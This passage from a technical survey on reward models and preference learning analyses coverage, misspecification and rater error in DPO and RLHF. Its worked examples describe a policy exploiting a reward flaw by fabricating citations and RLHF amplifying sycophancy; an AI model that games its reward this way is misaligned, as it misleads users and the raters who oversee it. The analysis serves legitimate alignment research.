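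On-policy learning does better because each round improves the data for the next one. After a round with $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the weights is at most proportional to $C/n$, where $C$ is smaller when the policy that supplied the responses covers the target better. The new policy is closer to the target, which lowers $C$, so the same number of new comparisons leaves a smaller error.

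Suppose the reference policy asks a clarifying question in 0.1% of its replies. Raters prefer such replies 67% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69, and no other feature matters. With $\beta=0.1$, the target policy asks a question in half of its replies. A pair provides information only if exactly one of its replies contains a question. The table shows three rounds of 10,000 comparisons, each starting from the low end of the range left by the previous round.

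| Round | Share of replies with a question | $C$ | Informative pairs | Share after the update, within one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 250 | 20 | 0.9% to 99% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 29 | 170 | 17% to 83% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.8 | 2,800 | 40% to 60% |

If all 30,000 pairs came from the reference policy, only 60 would be informative, and the range would be 6% to 94%. Narrowing the range to 40% to 60% with pairs from that policy would take about 1.4 million comparisons.

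The general theorem has the same pattern. If each batch exceeds a threshold proportional to $C$, on-policy DPO needs about $\max(R^2/\varepsilon^2,\;C\log(R/\varepsilon))$ comparisons in total, compared with $C/\varepsilon^2$ for offline learning. Poor initial coverage therefore no longer multiplies the number of comparisons needed for high accuracy. The constants are too large for the theorem to predict actual sample sizes. Even when rewards are no larger than 1, the bound on the squared error contains a factor of $52e^4$, or about 2,800, and the bound also grows with the number of features.

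The paper shows that the middle batches can be smaller under an additional assumption about how fast coverage improves. The early batches have to be large because coverage is poor, and the last batch has to be large because it determines the final accuracy.

Fresh samples give no information about features that the current policy never varies. If the reference policy never asked clarifying questions, no number of rounds would show whether raters like them. Even if 0.1% of its responses included one, a first batch of 100 comparisons would have an 82% chance of containing no informative pair. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the target's responses vary in every feature direction and that the first batch is large enough. New responses to old prompts also give no information about traits that matter only on other kinds of prompt.

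The paper proposes taking half of each batch from a fixed optimal design. Two rounds are then enough, with on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, however poor the reference policy's coverage is. But the developer has to compute a design over all possible responses to each prompt, which is impractical for free text unless the developer first restricts the responses to a pool of candidates.

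Zhao and colleagues also use two stages, but sample only from policies. For a KL-regularized objective and rewards of constant size, they need a number of comparisons of order

$$\max\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\;\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)\log N$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss and $\log N$ measures the size of the reward class. With $\beta=0.1$ and $D=10$, the two terms are equal at $\varepsilon=0.001$. Below that, greater accuracy still takes more comparisons, but their number no longer depends on $D$ except through the logarithm.

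*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also reports language-model experiments in which a reward model, instead of people, supplied the labels. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, five rounds of on-policy DPO raised the reward and the win rate against the starting model. With offline DPO, which made five passes over the first round's data, performance levelled off early and then got worse.

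The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts and measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The starting model's win rate was 32.0%. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%.

In both experiments, the on-policy runs received new labels in every round, while the offline runs reused one batch. The on-policy runs therefore had five times as many labels in the first experiment and three times as many in the second, which could account for part of their advantage. The results do not show how much of it came from better feature coverage, because they report win rates, rewards and benchmark scores but not $V(\pi)$.

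## When the assumed features are wrong

The case for trusting a learned reward on responses that nobody compared rests on four premises:

1. The true reward is nearly linear in $\phi$ on every response the policy will produce.
2. The developer fixed $\phi$ before seeing the comparisons.
3. The comparisons vary along every feature direction the policy uses.
4. Raters would judge the new responses by the same preference model as the old ones.

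If all four hold, the guarantees for linear rewards apply, with an adjustment for "nearly" that we work out below. We can confirm only part of this from the data.

Coverage is the easiest premise to check, because a developer can sample from the policy and compute the coefficient without any labels.

Whether $\phi$ was fixed depends on how the developer built the reward model. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual $\phi$ as the pretrained model with its last layer removed. This $\phi$ is fixed only if training on the preference labels doesn't change the rest of the network. If it does, one remedy is to learn $\phi$ from half of the comparisons and fit the weights on the other half, though the true reward then has to be nearly linear in the features learned from the first half.

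Held-out comparisons can test near-linearity and the preference model, but only on the kind of responses that raters have already compared. Jiang and Xie give the standard bound for a predictor chosen in advance. With probability $1-\delta$, its error rate on $n$ held-out examples is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its true error rate, which is an average over the distribution that supplied the comparisons. For 10,000 held-out comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.4 percentage points.

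### The same gap with and without the right feature

Suppose raters value each unit of specificity at 1 unit of reward and subtract 5 for a fabricated citation. Adding a fabricated citation makes a reply two units more specific, so it changes the true reward by 2 − 5 = −3. The reference policy fabricates a citation in 0.01% of its replies. A developer collects 1,000 comparisons, each between two replies that differ by one unit of specificity. There is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 replies contains a fabricated citation, and we assume none does.

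The compared responses never differ in fabricated citations. If $\phi$ records this feature as well as specificity, the coverage coefficient for adding a fabricated citation is infinite, and a pessimistic learner has no reason to add one.

If $\phi$ records only specificity, adding the citation looks like a move of two units along a well-covered direction, and the coefficient is 2. The learner estimates a gain of about 2 with a standard error of 0.14, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.3, but the true change is −3. Pessimism doesn't help, because even the lowest value in the interval is positive. As with humour in condolence letters, more comparisons of the same kind would only narrow the interval. Held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the error either, because the learned reward is correct on pairs without fabricated citations.

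Policy training then makes the error common. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.2$, the odds of a fabricated citation grow by a factor of $e^{2/0.2}$, or about 22,000, so the share of replies containing one rises from 0.01% to 69%. The learned reward rises by 1.4 while the true reward falls by 2.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this kind of failure by writing the learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious part. Training favours responses that score high on either part, and the paper gives a two-point example in which the rate of acceptable responses falls even though the reward looked predictive in training.

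Response coverage would have revealed the problem under either choice of $\phi$, because a density ratio doesn't depend on features. The ratio for replies with fabricated citations is about 6,900, but it would be just as large if the citations were genuine and raters strongly preferred them.

The features can also capture only part of what matters. Suppose $\phi$ records whether a reply has a citation but not whether the source exists, and the compared replies contain many genuine citations that raters liked. The citation feature then has excellent coverage, but the learned reward gives fabricated citations the same credit as real ones. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary deep-network features can create false confidence.

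### How a small error in the features grows

Now suppose the reward is close to linear everywhere, including on the policy's responses. For any pair that raters compared or the policy might produce, the true reward gap is $\theta\cdot z+\delta$, where $z$ is the feature difference, $|\delta|\le\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the misspecification.

We define $\varepsilon$ by gaps because errors that depend only on the prompt cancel. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for raters who give numerical scores. When a reward is correct except for a term that depends only on the prompt, fitting scores directly can leave an error that more data do not remove. Fitting differences between scores avoids this error. With linear rewards, taking differences can increase the variance, so neither method is always better.

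To isolate the effect of misspecification, suppose that raters report reward gaps exactly and that we fit the weights by least squares. Then

$$\hat\theta-\theta=\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\delta_i$$

For a new pair with feature difference $u$, the resulting bias satisfies

$$|u\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n|u^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}z_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(u^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}z_i)^2}\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|u\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$$

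The first step uses $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$, and the second holds because an average is at most the root of the average square. The new pair's own gap can also depart from linearity by $\varepsilon$, so the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\big(1+\|u\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}\big)$$

The coverage coefficient therefore multiplies misspecification as well as noise, but more data does not reduce the misspecification term. Under an optimal design the coefficient is at most $\sqrt d$, and the bound becomes $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt d)$. With 4,096 features the bound is $65\varepsilon$, so guaranteeing an error below 1 requires an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.015. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives this argument for directly observed scores.

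The citation example attains the bound. If specificity is the only feature, the linear reward with the smallest worst-case error gives it a weight of −2/3. That reward misses both the compared gaps of 1 and the gap of −3 by 5/3, so $\varepsilon=5/3$. With a coefficient of 2, the bound is $5/3\times3=5$, which equals the difference between the predicted gap of 2 and the true gap of −3. But from the comparisons alone, $\varepsilon$ would appear to be zero, because a weight of 1 fits them perfectly.

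When coverage is poor, a tiny $\varepsilon$ can reverse a ranking. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, where the scored responses have features (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Weights of (0.5, −0.5) predict rewards of 0.005 and −0.005, each off by $\varepsilon$ from the true rewards of −0.005 and 0.005. Least squares on a large data set fits weights close to (−0.5, 0.5), so it predicts a reward of about −0.5 for a new response with features (2, 1), whose true reward is 0.5.

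A standard algorithm that explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty fails on this example. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate but the bias does not, so the algorithm ends up with high confidence in the wrong answer. The ellipsoid in pessimistic maximum likelihood has the same weakness, because its width accounts only for label noise. Lattimore and colleagues propose widening the bonus by an amount that in our notation is $\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_i|u^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}z_i|$, and a pessimistic learner could subtract the same amount. This requires knowing $\varepsilon$, and when they wrote the paper they knew of no algorithm for this setting that did as well without it.

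### What changes when raters choose instead of scoring

Real comparisons produce choices, so the fit is logistic. Let $g_i$ be the true gap in comparison $i$. With enough labels for the noise to average out, the maximum-likelihood weights satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\big[\sigma(g_i)-\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot z_i)\big]=0$$

By the mean value theorem, the bracket equals $h_i\,(g_i-\hat\theta\cdot z_i)$, where $h_i$ is the slope of the logistic function somewhere between the true gap and the fitted one. The fit is therefore least squares with weight $h_i$ on each comparison. Repeating the steps above gives

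$$|u\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar h}{h_{\min}}}\;\|u\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average weight and $h_{\min}$ the smallest. If all the weights are equal, the bound is the same as for least squares. If true and fitted gaps go up to 5, the extra factor is at most 6.1. That is much milder than the factor of 150 that the same range can contribute to the bound on label noise. A related result in *Eluder dimension* (2026) concerns bandits with logistic and similar rewards, where a worst-case curvature factor moves to a lower-order term once the analysis considers only models close to the best one.

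Choices make misspecification harder to notice when reward gaps are large. Separating a true gap of 6 from a predicted gap of 5 by two standard errors takes about 1,500 labels, compared with about 19 for a true gap of 1 and a predicted gap of 0.

Held-out error also understates the problem, even when labels are plentiful. The root-mean-square error of least squares over the compared pairs is at most $\varepsilon$, because the nearest linear reward already achieves that. As with label noise, the factor of $\sqrt d$ matters because policy training favours the responses with the highest learned reward. With 4,096 features under an optimal design, a reward model could have an error of 0.01 on held-out comparisons and 0.65 on the response the policy is most likely to give.

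### Results on approximately linear rewards

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, constructed a problem that largely rules out avoiding the factor of $\sqrt d$ by using a cleverer method than least squares. Their theorems concern sequential decisions, but Lattimore and colleagues adapted the construction to bandit problems, such as rating whole responses to a prompt, in which each choice earns a reward at once and has no later consequences.

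Suppose that one of $k$ responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. We give each response a random feature vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular, and if $d\ge 8\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$, some choice of them keeps the inner product of every pair within $\varepsilon$ of zero. If we use the best response's feature vector as the weights, the predicted reward is 1 for that response and within $\varepsilon$ of 0 for all others, so the true reward is within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function of the features. But we chose the vectors without regard to which response is best, so they don't help us find it.

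Lattimore and colleagues prove that a learner guaranteed to find the good response among $k$ responses must try at least $(k+1)/2$ of them on average, even if it sees exact rewards and uses earlier results to choose each trial. With a million responses and an error of 0.25, this bound can hold with 1,769 features. A comparison gives no more information than the exact rewards of the two responses, so a learner that sees only comparisons needs at least 250,000 of them on average.

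They also show how the difficulty depends on the accuracy demanded. For any $\Delta>\varepsilon$, there are features for which coming within $\Delta$ of the best response takes at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}\Big)^2\right)$$

trials. With 4,096 features and $\Delta=4\varepsilon$, that is 39 trillion. If we accept a loss slightly above $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$, or $183\varepsilon$ here, $4d\log\log d+16$ trials are enough for any set of features, which is about 35,000. The loss that a learner can guarantee at reasonable cost is therefore of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

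For a learner that chooses repeatedly among $k$ actions and sees noisy rewards, their bound on the total loss after $n$ rounds is a constant times

$$\sqrt{dn\log(nk)}+\varepsilon n\sqrt d\,\log n$$

The first term becomes negligible per round as $n$ grows, but the second does not.

The sequential theorem of Du and colleagues hides the reward at the bottom of a binary tree, where only one sequence of $H$ two-way choices reaches it. Linear features approximate the value of every policy to within $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that returns a policy within ½ of the best, with probability 0.9, still has to sample at least on the order of

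$$\min\{|S|,\;2^H,\;\exp(d\varepsilon^2/16)\}$$

trajectories, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This is true even if the algorithm knows where every choice leads. Lattimore and colleagues prove a matching kind of positive result for a learner with a simulator that can start from any state. Its loss is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step discounts rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon alone multiplies the error by 10,000. These sequential results bear on methods that estimate the value of partial responses token by token.

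Response coverage allows a better method. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies regression when the density ratio of the test distribution to the training distribution is at most $C$. It shows that least squares can have a squared test error of almost $C\varepsilon^2$, even with infinite data and only two candidate functions.

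With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, suppose one candidate is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, and another is exactly right on 99% of the training data but wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 1%, where all the test data lie. Both have a mean squared training error of 0.0025, so a tiny change can make least squares select the second candidate, whose test error is ten times as large. The alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least $3\varepsilon$. In this example, only the 1% remains, so the method selects the first candidate. With enough data, its squared test error is of order $\varepsilon^2$, whatever $C$ is.

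Feature coverage alone allows no such repair. In the problem with one good response, an optimal design keeps every coefficient at or below $\sqrt d$, but most responses have an infinite density ratio and no method can find the good one without a lot of data. Amortila and colleagues note the same difference between the two kinds of coverage in offline reinforcement learning, where earlier lower bounds show that error amplification is unavoidable under a structural measure of coverage. Feature coverage is easier to satisfy than response coverage, but its guarantee is more sensitive to errors in the assumed features.

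### What richer features and fresh comparisons can repair

A defender of the optimistic argument can recommend richer features, which bring the nearest linear reward closer to the true one. In the citation example, adding a feature for fabricated citations reduces $\varepsilon$ to zero and turns a confident error into a visible gap in coverage. But the developer has to think of fabricated citations, or use features that happen to distinguish them from real ones.

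More features also raise the coverage requirement, as any enlargement of the reward class can. Even with an optimal design each time, going from 100 features with $\varepsilon=0.1$ to 10,000 features with $\varepsilon=0.02$ makes the features five times more accurate but weakens the guarantee, because the bound $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt d)$ rises from 1.1 to 2.0.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, observe that the error $\varepsilon$ falls as features accumulate even if they carry no information about the reward, so a falling $\varepsilon$ is not evidence that the new features are informative. With a million responses, only one of them good, 1,769 random features give an error of 0.25, and four times as many halve it. In both cases $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is about 10.5. In their analysis, an $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ of at most 1/100 is enough to efficiently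 find a response within ¼ of the best. For 4,096 features, that means an error below 0.00016. They chose that threshold for simplicity and expect efficient learning to be possible somewhat above it. Richer features therefore improve the worst-case guarantee only if they reduce the error faster than $1/\sqrt d$.

Another reply is that all these constructions are worst cases, and that small misspecification does little harm when coverage is good. The formula supports this. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a coefficient of 2, the error is at most 0.3, which would turn an even preference into 57%. The lower bounds also rely on features unrelated to the reward, and features from a pretrained language model are presumably better than that. However, $\varepsilon$ has to bound the error on the policy's responses as well as on the compared ones, and the old comparisons cannot establish this. A developer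 who estimates $\varepsilon$ from held-out data and multiplies it by the coefficient is assuming that the estimate also holds for the policy's responses.

The most convincing reply is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's own outputs. In the citation example, the learned reward predicts that raters will prefer the response with the fabricated citation 88% of the time, but they prefer it only 5% of the time. Ten comparisons would almost certainly expose the error. Lattimore and colleagues also provide theoretical support, noting that when the test responses come from the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$, so the misspecification term is not multiplied by $d$. Fresh comparisons meet this condition for the current policy.

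The protection lasts only until the policy changes again. Once the developer has corrected the reward for fabricated citations, further training may lead the policy to exploit another flaw that $\phi$ omits, such as invented quotations. Fresh comparisons also catch a problem only if it appears in the sample. When they do catch one, the developer can trust the corrected reward on those responses because raters have now judged them, so the developer is still relying on response coverage.

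### When raters are the weak point

New comparisons help only if raters can see what is wrong. A rater who doesn't check sources may mistake a fabricated citation for a real one and prefer the more specific reply. Her choice fits a gap of +2, but the reward she would assign after checking is −3. Her labels then all agree with the wrong prediction, and neither richer features nor better coverage corrects it. This is most likely on responses unfamiliar to the raters, because policy training selects for whatever earns their approval.

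Raters' choices may also fit no reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that when different attributes decide different comparisons, preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper also cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences among different kinds of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise choices are not enough. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that such problems motivate methods that drop the single reward and treat alignment as a game between policies.

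*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94.4% of the time, and c to b 64.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these frequencies require reward gaps of 3.9, 2.8 and 0.6, which add up to 7.3. But for any reward function, the gaps around a cycle add up to zero, so it must miss at least one of the required gaps by 2.4 or more. Therefore $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.4 for every possible $\phi$.

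The fitted reward can then favour the wrong responses even among those that raters compared. If we weight pairs by how often the base policy produces them, the average log-odds in the example favour a and b over c and d by about 0.3, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives a and b a lower average reward than c and d. Unlike a fabricated citation that no rater has seen, this failure is detectable in the data, because a developer who repeats the comparisons among b, c and d will find that the preferences form a cycle.

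## Do neural reward models have suitable features?

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token prediction layer with a linear head that outputs one number. The network maps the prompt $x$ and response $y$ to a hidden vector, the last-layer features $\phi(x,y)$, and the head computes the score $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$.

Training only the head would keep $\phi$ fixed, but most developers train the whole network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what one gradient step does when the features are frozen. After a step on a single comparison, the score of any other response $\bar y$ to any prompt $\bar x$ changes by

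$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\;\phi(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its features point the way the preferred response differed from the other one, whatever words it contains.

Training the network parameters $W$ as well adds a second term, $\eta g\,\nabla_W r(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot[\nabla_W r(x,y^+)-\nabla_W r(x,y^-)]$, to first order in $\eta$. If $W$ changes little, these gradients stay nearly constant, and the model is still roughly linear with the gradients as extra features, though there are billions of them. If $W$ changes more, the comparisons determine the features as well as the weights.

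When the features are frozen, each training step adds a multiple of a feature difference to the head, so the weight never changes along a direction in which no compared pair differed. A head that starts near zero therefore gives an uncovered feature almost no weight. This is sensible for irrelevant features but bad for fabricated citations, which the reward should penalize. The coverage coefficient is infinite in both cases because it allows for every weight that fits the data, not just the one gradient descent reaches.

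Whether a linear guarantee is useful for a neural reward model depends on four things we can measure: how many directions the comparisons vary along, whether a head on frozen features does as well as full fine-tuning, whether the ranking stays the same when the wording or subject changes, and whether the features distinguish quality from length and other traits that often accompany it.

### How many directions the comparisons use

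*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes the feature difference for each of 550,000 comparisons, then applies principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Apart from a centring step, these directions are the eigenvectors of the difference covariance $\Sigma_D$. The paper uses each direction as a reward head and tests it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning.

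The first direction alone did as well as a trained head. On the 2,048 features of Gemma-2B-RM, an open-source reward model, it ranked 73.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 73.3% for a head trained on the same 550,000 comparisons. On Llama3-8B-RM the figures were 86.9% and 86.2%. This is surprising because $\Sigma_D$ does not depend on the labels, which the method uses only for centring and to decide which end of the direction is good.

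Luo and colleagues offer a derivation of why preference learning should find an eigenvector, but it has a sign problem. For small gaps, the probability of the wrong choice is about $\tfrac12-\tfrac14 w\cdot z$, so with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights the gradient vanishes when

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[z]-\tfrac14\Sigma_D w-2\lambda w=0$$

They centre the differences so that $\mathbb E[z]=0$, and write an unspecified constant $c$ where the equation has $-\tfrac14$. If the mean is zero and the constant is negative, as it should be, the only solution is $w=0$. Without centring, the solution is $w=2(\Sigma_D+8\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbb E[z]$, which is generally not an eigenvector.

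A likelier explanation is that both networks were already reward models. Fine-tuning on comparisons pushes the features of preferred responses along $\theta$ and those of rejected responses in the opposite direction. Compared pairs then differ mostly along $\theta$, so the first eigenvector is close to the old head. If this explanation is right, the result is evidence about what fine-tuning does to features, and much weaker evidence about how many things raters care about.

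They also combined heads, weighting each by how well it fitted a few comparisons from a new task. Accuracy stopped improving at about 100 of the 2,048 heads, which they attribute to the meaningful directions lying within the first 100. If the effective dimension were 100, the earlier worst-case bound for 100,000 comparisons would fall from 13 to about 0.3. But they chose the weights using only 15 labels per category on RewardBench and 5 on the other benchmark, and so few labels would be very unlikely to reveal a benefit from the 500th direction even if there were one.

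A low effective dimension can also be misleading. Suppose one compared pair in 10,000 differs in a fabricated citation, and this difference is as large as a typical one. It accounts for about 0.01% of the variance, so keeping only the directions that explain 99.9% of the variance may well discard it. Fine-tuning can lower the dimension in a similar way, by giving nearly the same features to responses that raters would distinguish side by side. The comparisons then cover every remaining direction, but the true reward is no longer close to linear in those directions.

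*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) suggests that a short list of named traits does not account for the scores either. It used a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 400,000 comparisons, to measure how far real responses lay from the centre of each of several preference dimensions. Some responses lay far from every centre, and the paper calls the mechanism behind their scores uncertain.

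A reward can also be simple in the sense of being sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few coordinates even though the comparisons may vary in many directions. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) tests sparsity on the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B by penalizing the absolute size of the weights, and reports that it can improve accuracy by at least 3%. This is modest evidence that many of the coordinates mostly add noise.

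### Training only the head

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, compared small models trained on frozen features with fine-tuned language models. They sampled responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, had a stronger reward model choose between them, and corrupted between 5% and 45% of the choices. The training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 pairs. The small models were LightGBM, which uses decision trees, and a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters. Both used frozen features from Gemma-2B.

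With few or very noisy labels, the small models on frozen features matched or beat the fine-tuned ones. On harmlessness, they did about as well throughout. On helpfulness, a fine-tuned Gemma-2B was better and gained more from additional and cleaner labels. We would expect this if frozen features have a larger misspecification error and a smaller noise error, because more labels reduce only the noise error. The frozen features probably lack some of what makes a reply helpful, or encode it in a form that the small models cannot learn to use from 10,000 pairs. A linear head is probably not the cause of the shortfall, since the small models were nonlinear.

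*Less is Enough* (2026) finds the same ordering on RewardBench. It compares training only the head with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the network, and LoRA consistently gives larger improvements. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, a trained head on the frozen features of Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, reached 75.9% on RewardBench, while one on the features of Llama3-8B-RM reached about 87%. The two differ in model family as well as in reward training, so not all of that gap comes from fine-tuning. Reweighting the principal directions with 15 labels per category brought Gemma-2-9B up to 83.0%. (The text of the paper describes gains over the trained head of 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on the second benchmark, but these match its column for random heads. Against the trained head, the table gives 9.4% and 6.7%.)

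A poor score with a frozen network does not always mean poor features. In *OR Else* (2026), a head with about a million parameters on a frozen, compressed Llama-3.2-1B ranked only 60–61% of its own 8,000 training pairs correctly. A linear head with 2,048 features, fitted by least squares to 8,000 random labels, would get about 72% of them right, because it has about one weight for every four labels. The head in *OR Else* was therefore far from making full use of its features.

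*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), however, gets strong results by training a linear head on frozen features of models that process images and text, using pairs made by altering captions. The choice of layer and comparisons determines which signals the head learns. The last layer is therefore one of many options, and a property that is hard to read there may be easy to read a few layers earlier.

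Fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons can also damage features that the network learned from far more text. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) tried to prevent this. The derivation starts with a reward trained against an adversarial policy that maximizes the learned reward with a KL penalty. Substituting the formula for that policy into the objective produces two penalties, a DPO loss and a next-token prediction loss. The practical version keeps the language-model head and trains it alongside the reward head on the same hidden states. The next-token penalty helped more than the DPO penalty.

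*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty, which trains the retained language-model head to reproduce a stronger model's responses. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B and trained on responses judged by GPT-4o, the method raised the RewardBench average from 70.3% to 79.5%. The method also changes the training pairs and the loss, so the gain reflects all three changes.

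### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues ask why the choice of head matters so much. An explicit reward model has the linear head described above, while an implicit one, as in DPO, has no separate head and uses $\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ as the reward. Both can start from the same network and be trained on the same comparisons with the same loss, yet earlier studies found that implicit models usually rank unseen responses less accurately.

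Their theorem covers a simplified case. The features are frozen, every training response is a single token, and both models can fit the training labels perfectly. After training by gradient descent with a small enough step, they rank pairs of tokens that never appeared in training. The implicit model scores exactly 50%. The explicit model eventually gets right every pair that the maximum-margin separator gets right, where the separator is

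$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\cdot z_i\ge1\ \text{ for every comparison } i$$

The implicit model fails because a language model has a separate weight vector for each token. In a comparison of two single-token responses, the normalizing constant cancels, so a training step changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The reward gap between two unseen tokens therefore stays at zero throughout training, as in the unstructured reward class.

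The explicit model shares one weight vector across all responses, but the theorem guarantees nothing beyond $u^*$. In the earlier example, where the better response is always one unit higher in quality and one unit longer, the separator is (½, ½), which prefers a reply that is one unit worse and two units longer. If the features of two new responses differ only in a direction no comparison varied, $u^*$ gives them equal scores and the theorem guarantees nothing about their order. Perfect fit is also a strong assumption, because raters contradict one another. Finally, the head's norm keeps growing as it fits separable data, so the theorem covers only the order of responses, while policy training also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores.

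Razin and colleagues then trained the full networks, so the features could also change. In a controlled test, they used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned to rank these responses perfectly, both as explicit and as implicit reward models. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

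That is far worse than the chance-level accuracy in the theorem. With longer responses, raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another that would fit in the same place, so training can lower the probability of paraphrases of the answers it is meant to favour. To check the explicit result against the theorem, they computed $u^*$, which ranked every paraphrased pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models.

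Their larger experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback, a general chat data set, or on mathematics.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
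| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Paraphrasing or translating the chat responses lowers the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points, about a third of their advantage over guessing. Some of this drop may be legitimate, since GPT-4.1 did the rewriting and could have fixed a badly written response. Still, the result is far from the perfect score in the controlled test, where the models only had to learn agreement.

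The last row is the result we would expect from a lack of feature coverage. Comparisons of correct with incorrect solutions contain little information about tone or relevance, so we would not expect a head trained on them to rank chat responses well. But the same result would appear if the network represented correctness in mathematics and quality in conversation with unrelated features. Computing the coverage coefficient of the chat pairs under the mathematics data could distinguish these explanations. If the coefficient were low and the accuracy were still 50%, the assumption of shared weights would be wrong.

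In the third row, however, the implicit models are better by ten points, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. They do rule out a popular explanation for why implicit models are generally weaker, that such a model must learn to write good answers in order to recognize them. When the task was to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once, an implicit model based on Pythia-1B reached 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, even though it could not produce a single correct route.

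Training can at least partly correct a reward model's sensitivity to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase. The resulting models were also more robust to other kinds of rewriting not seen in training, and using them for alignment produced better outputs. So the networks can learn features that depend less on wording, but the ordinary loss doesn't require them to.

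### When the best style depends on the prompt

A reply that suits a lawyer may not suit a teenager, so the features have to include interactions between the prompt and the response, as in the earlier example of humour in condolence letters. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests only for these interactions.

For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each meant to make a different response the right choice. For the term "armed robbery", one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

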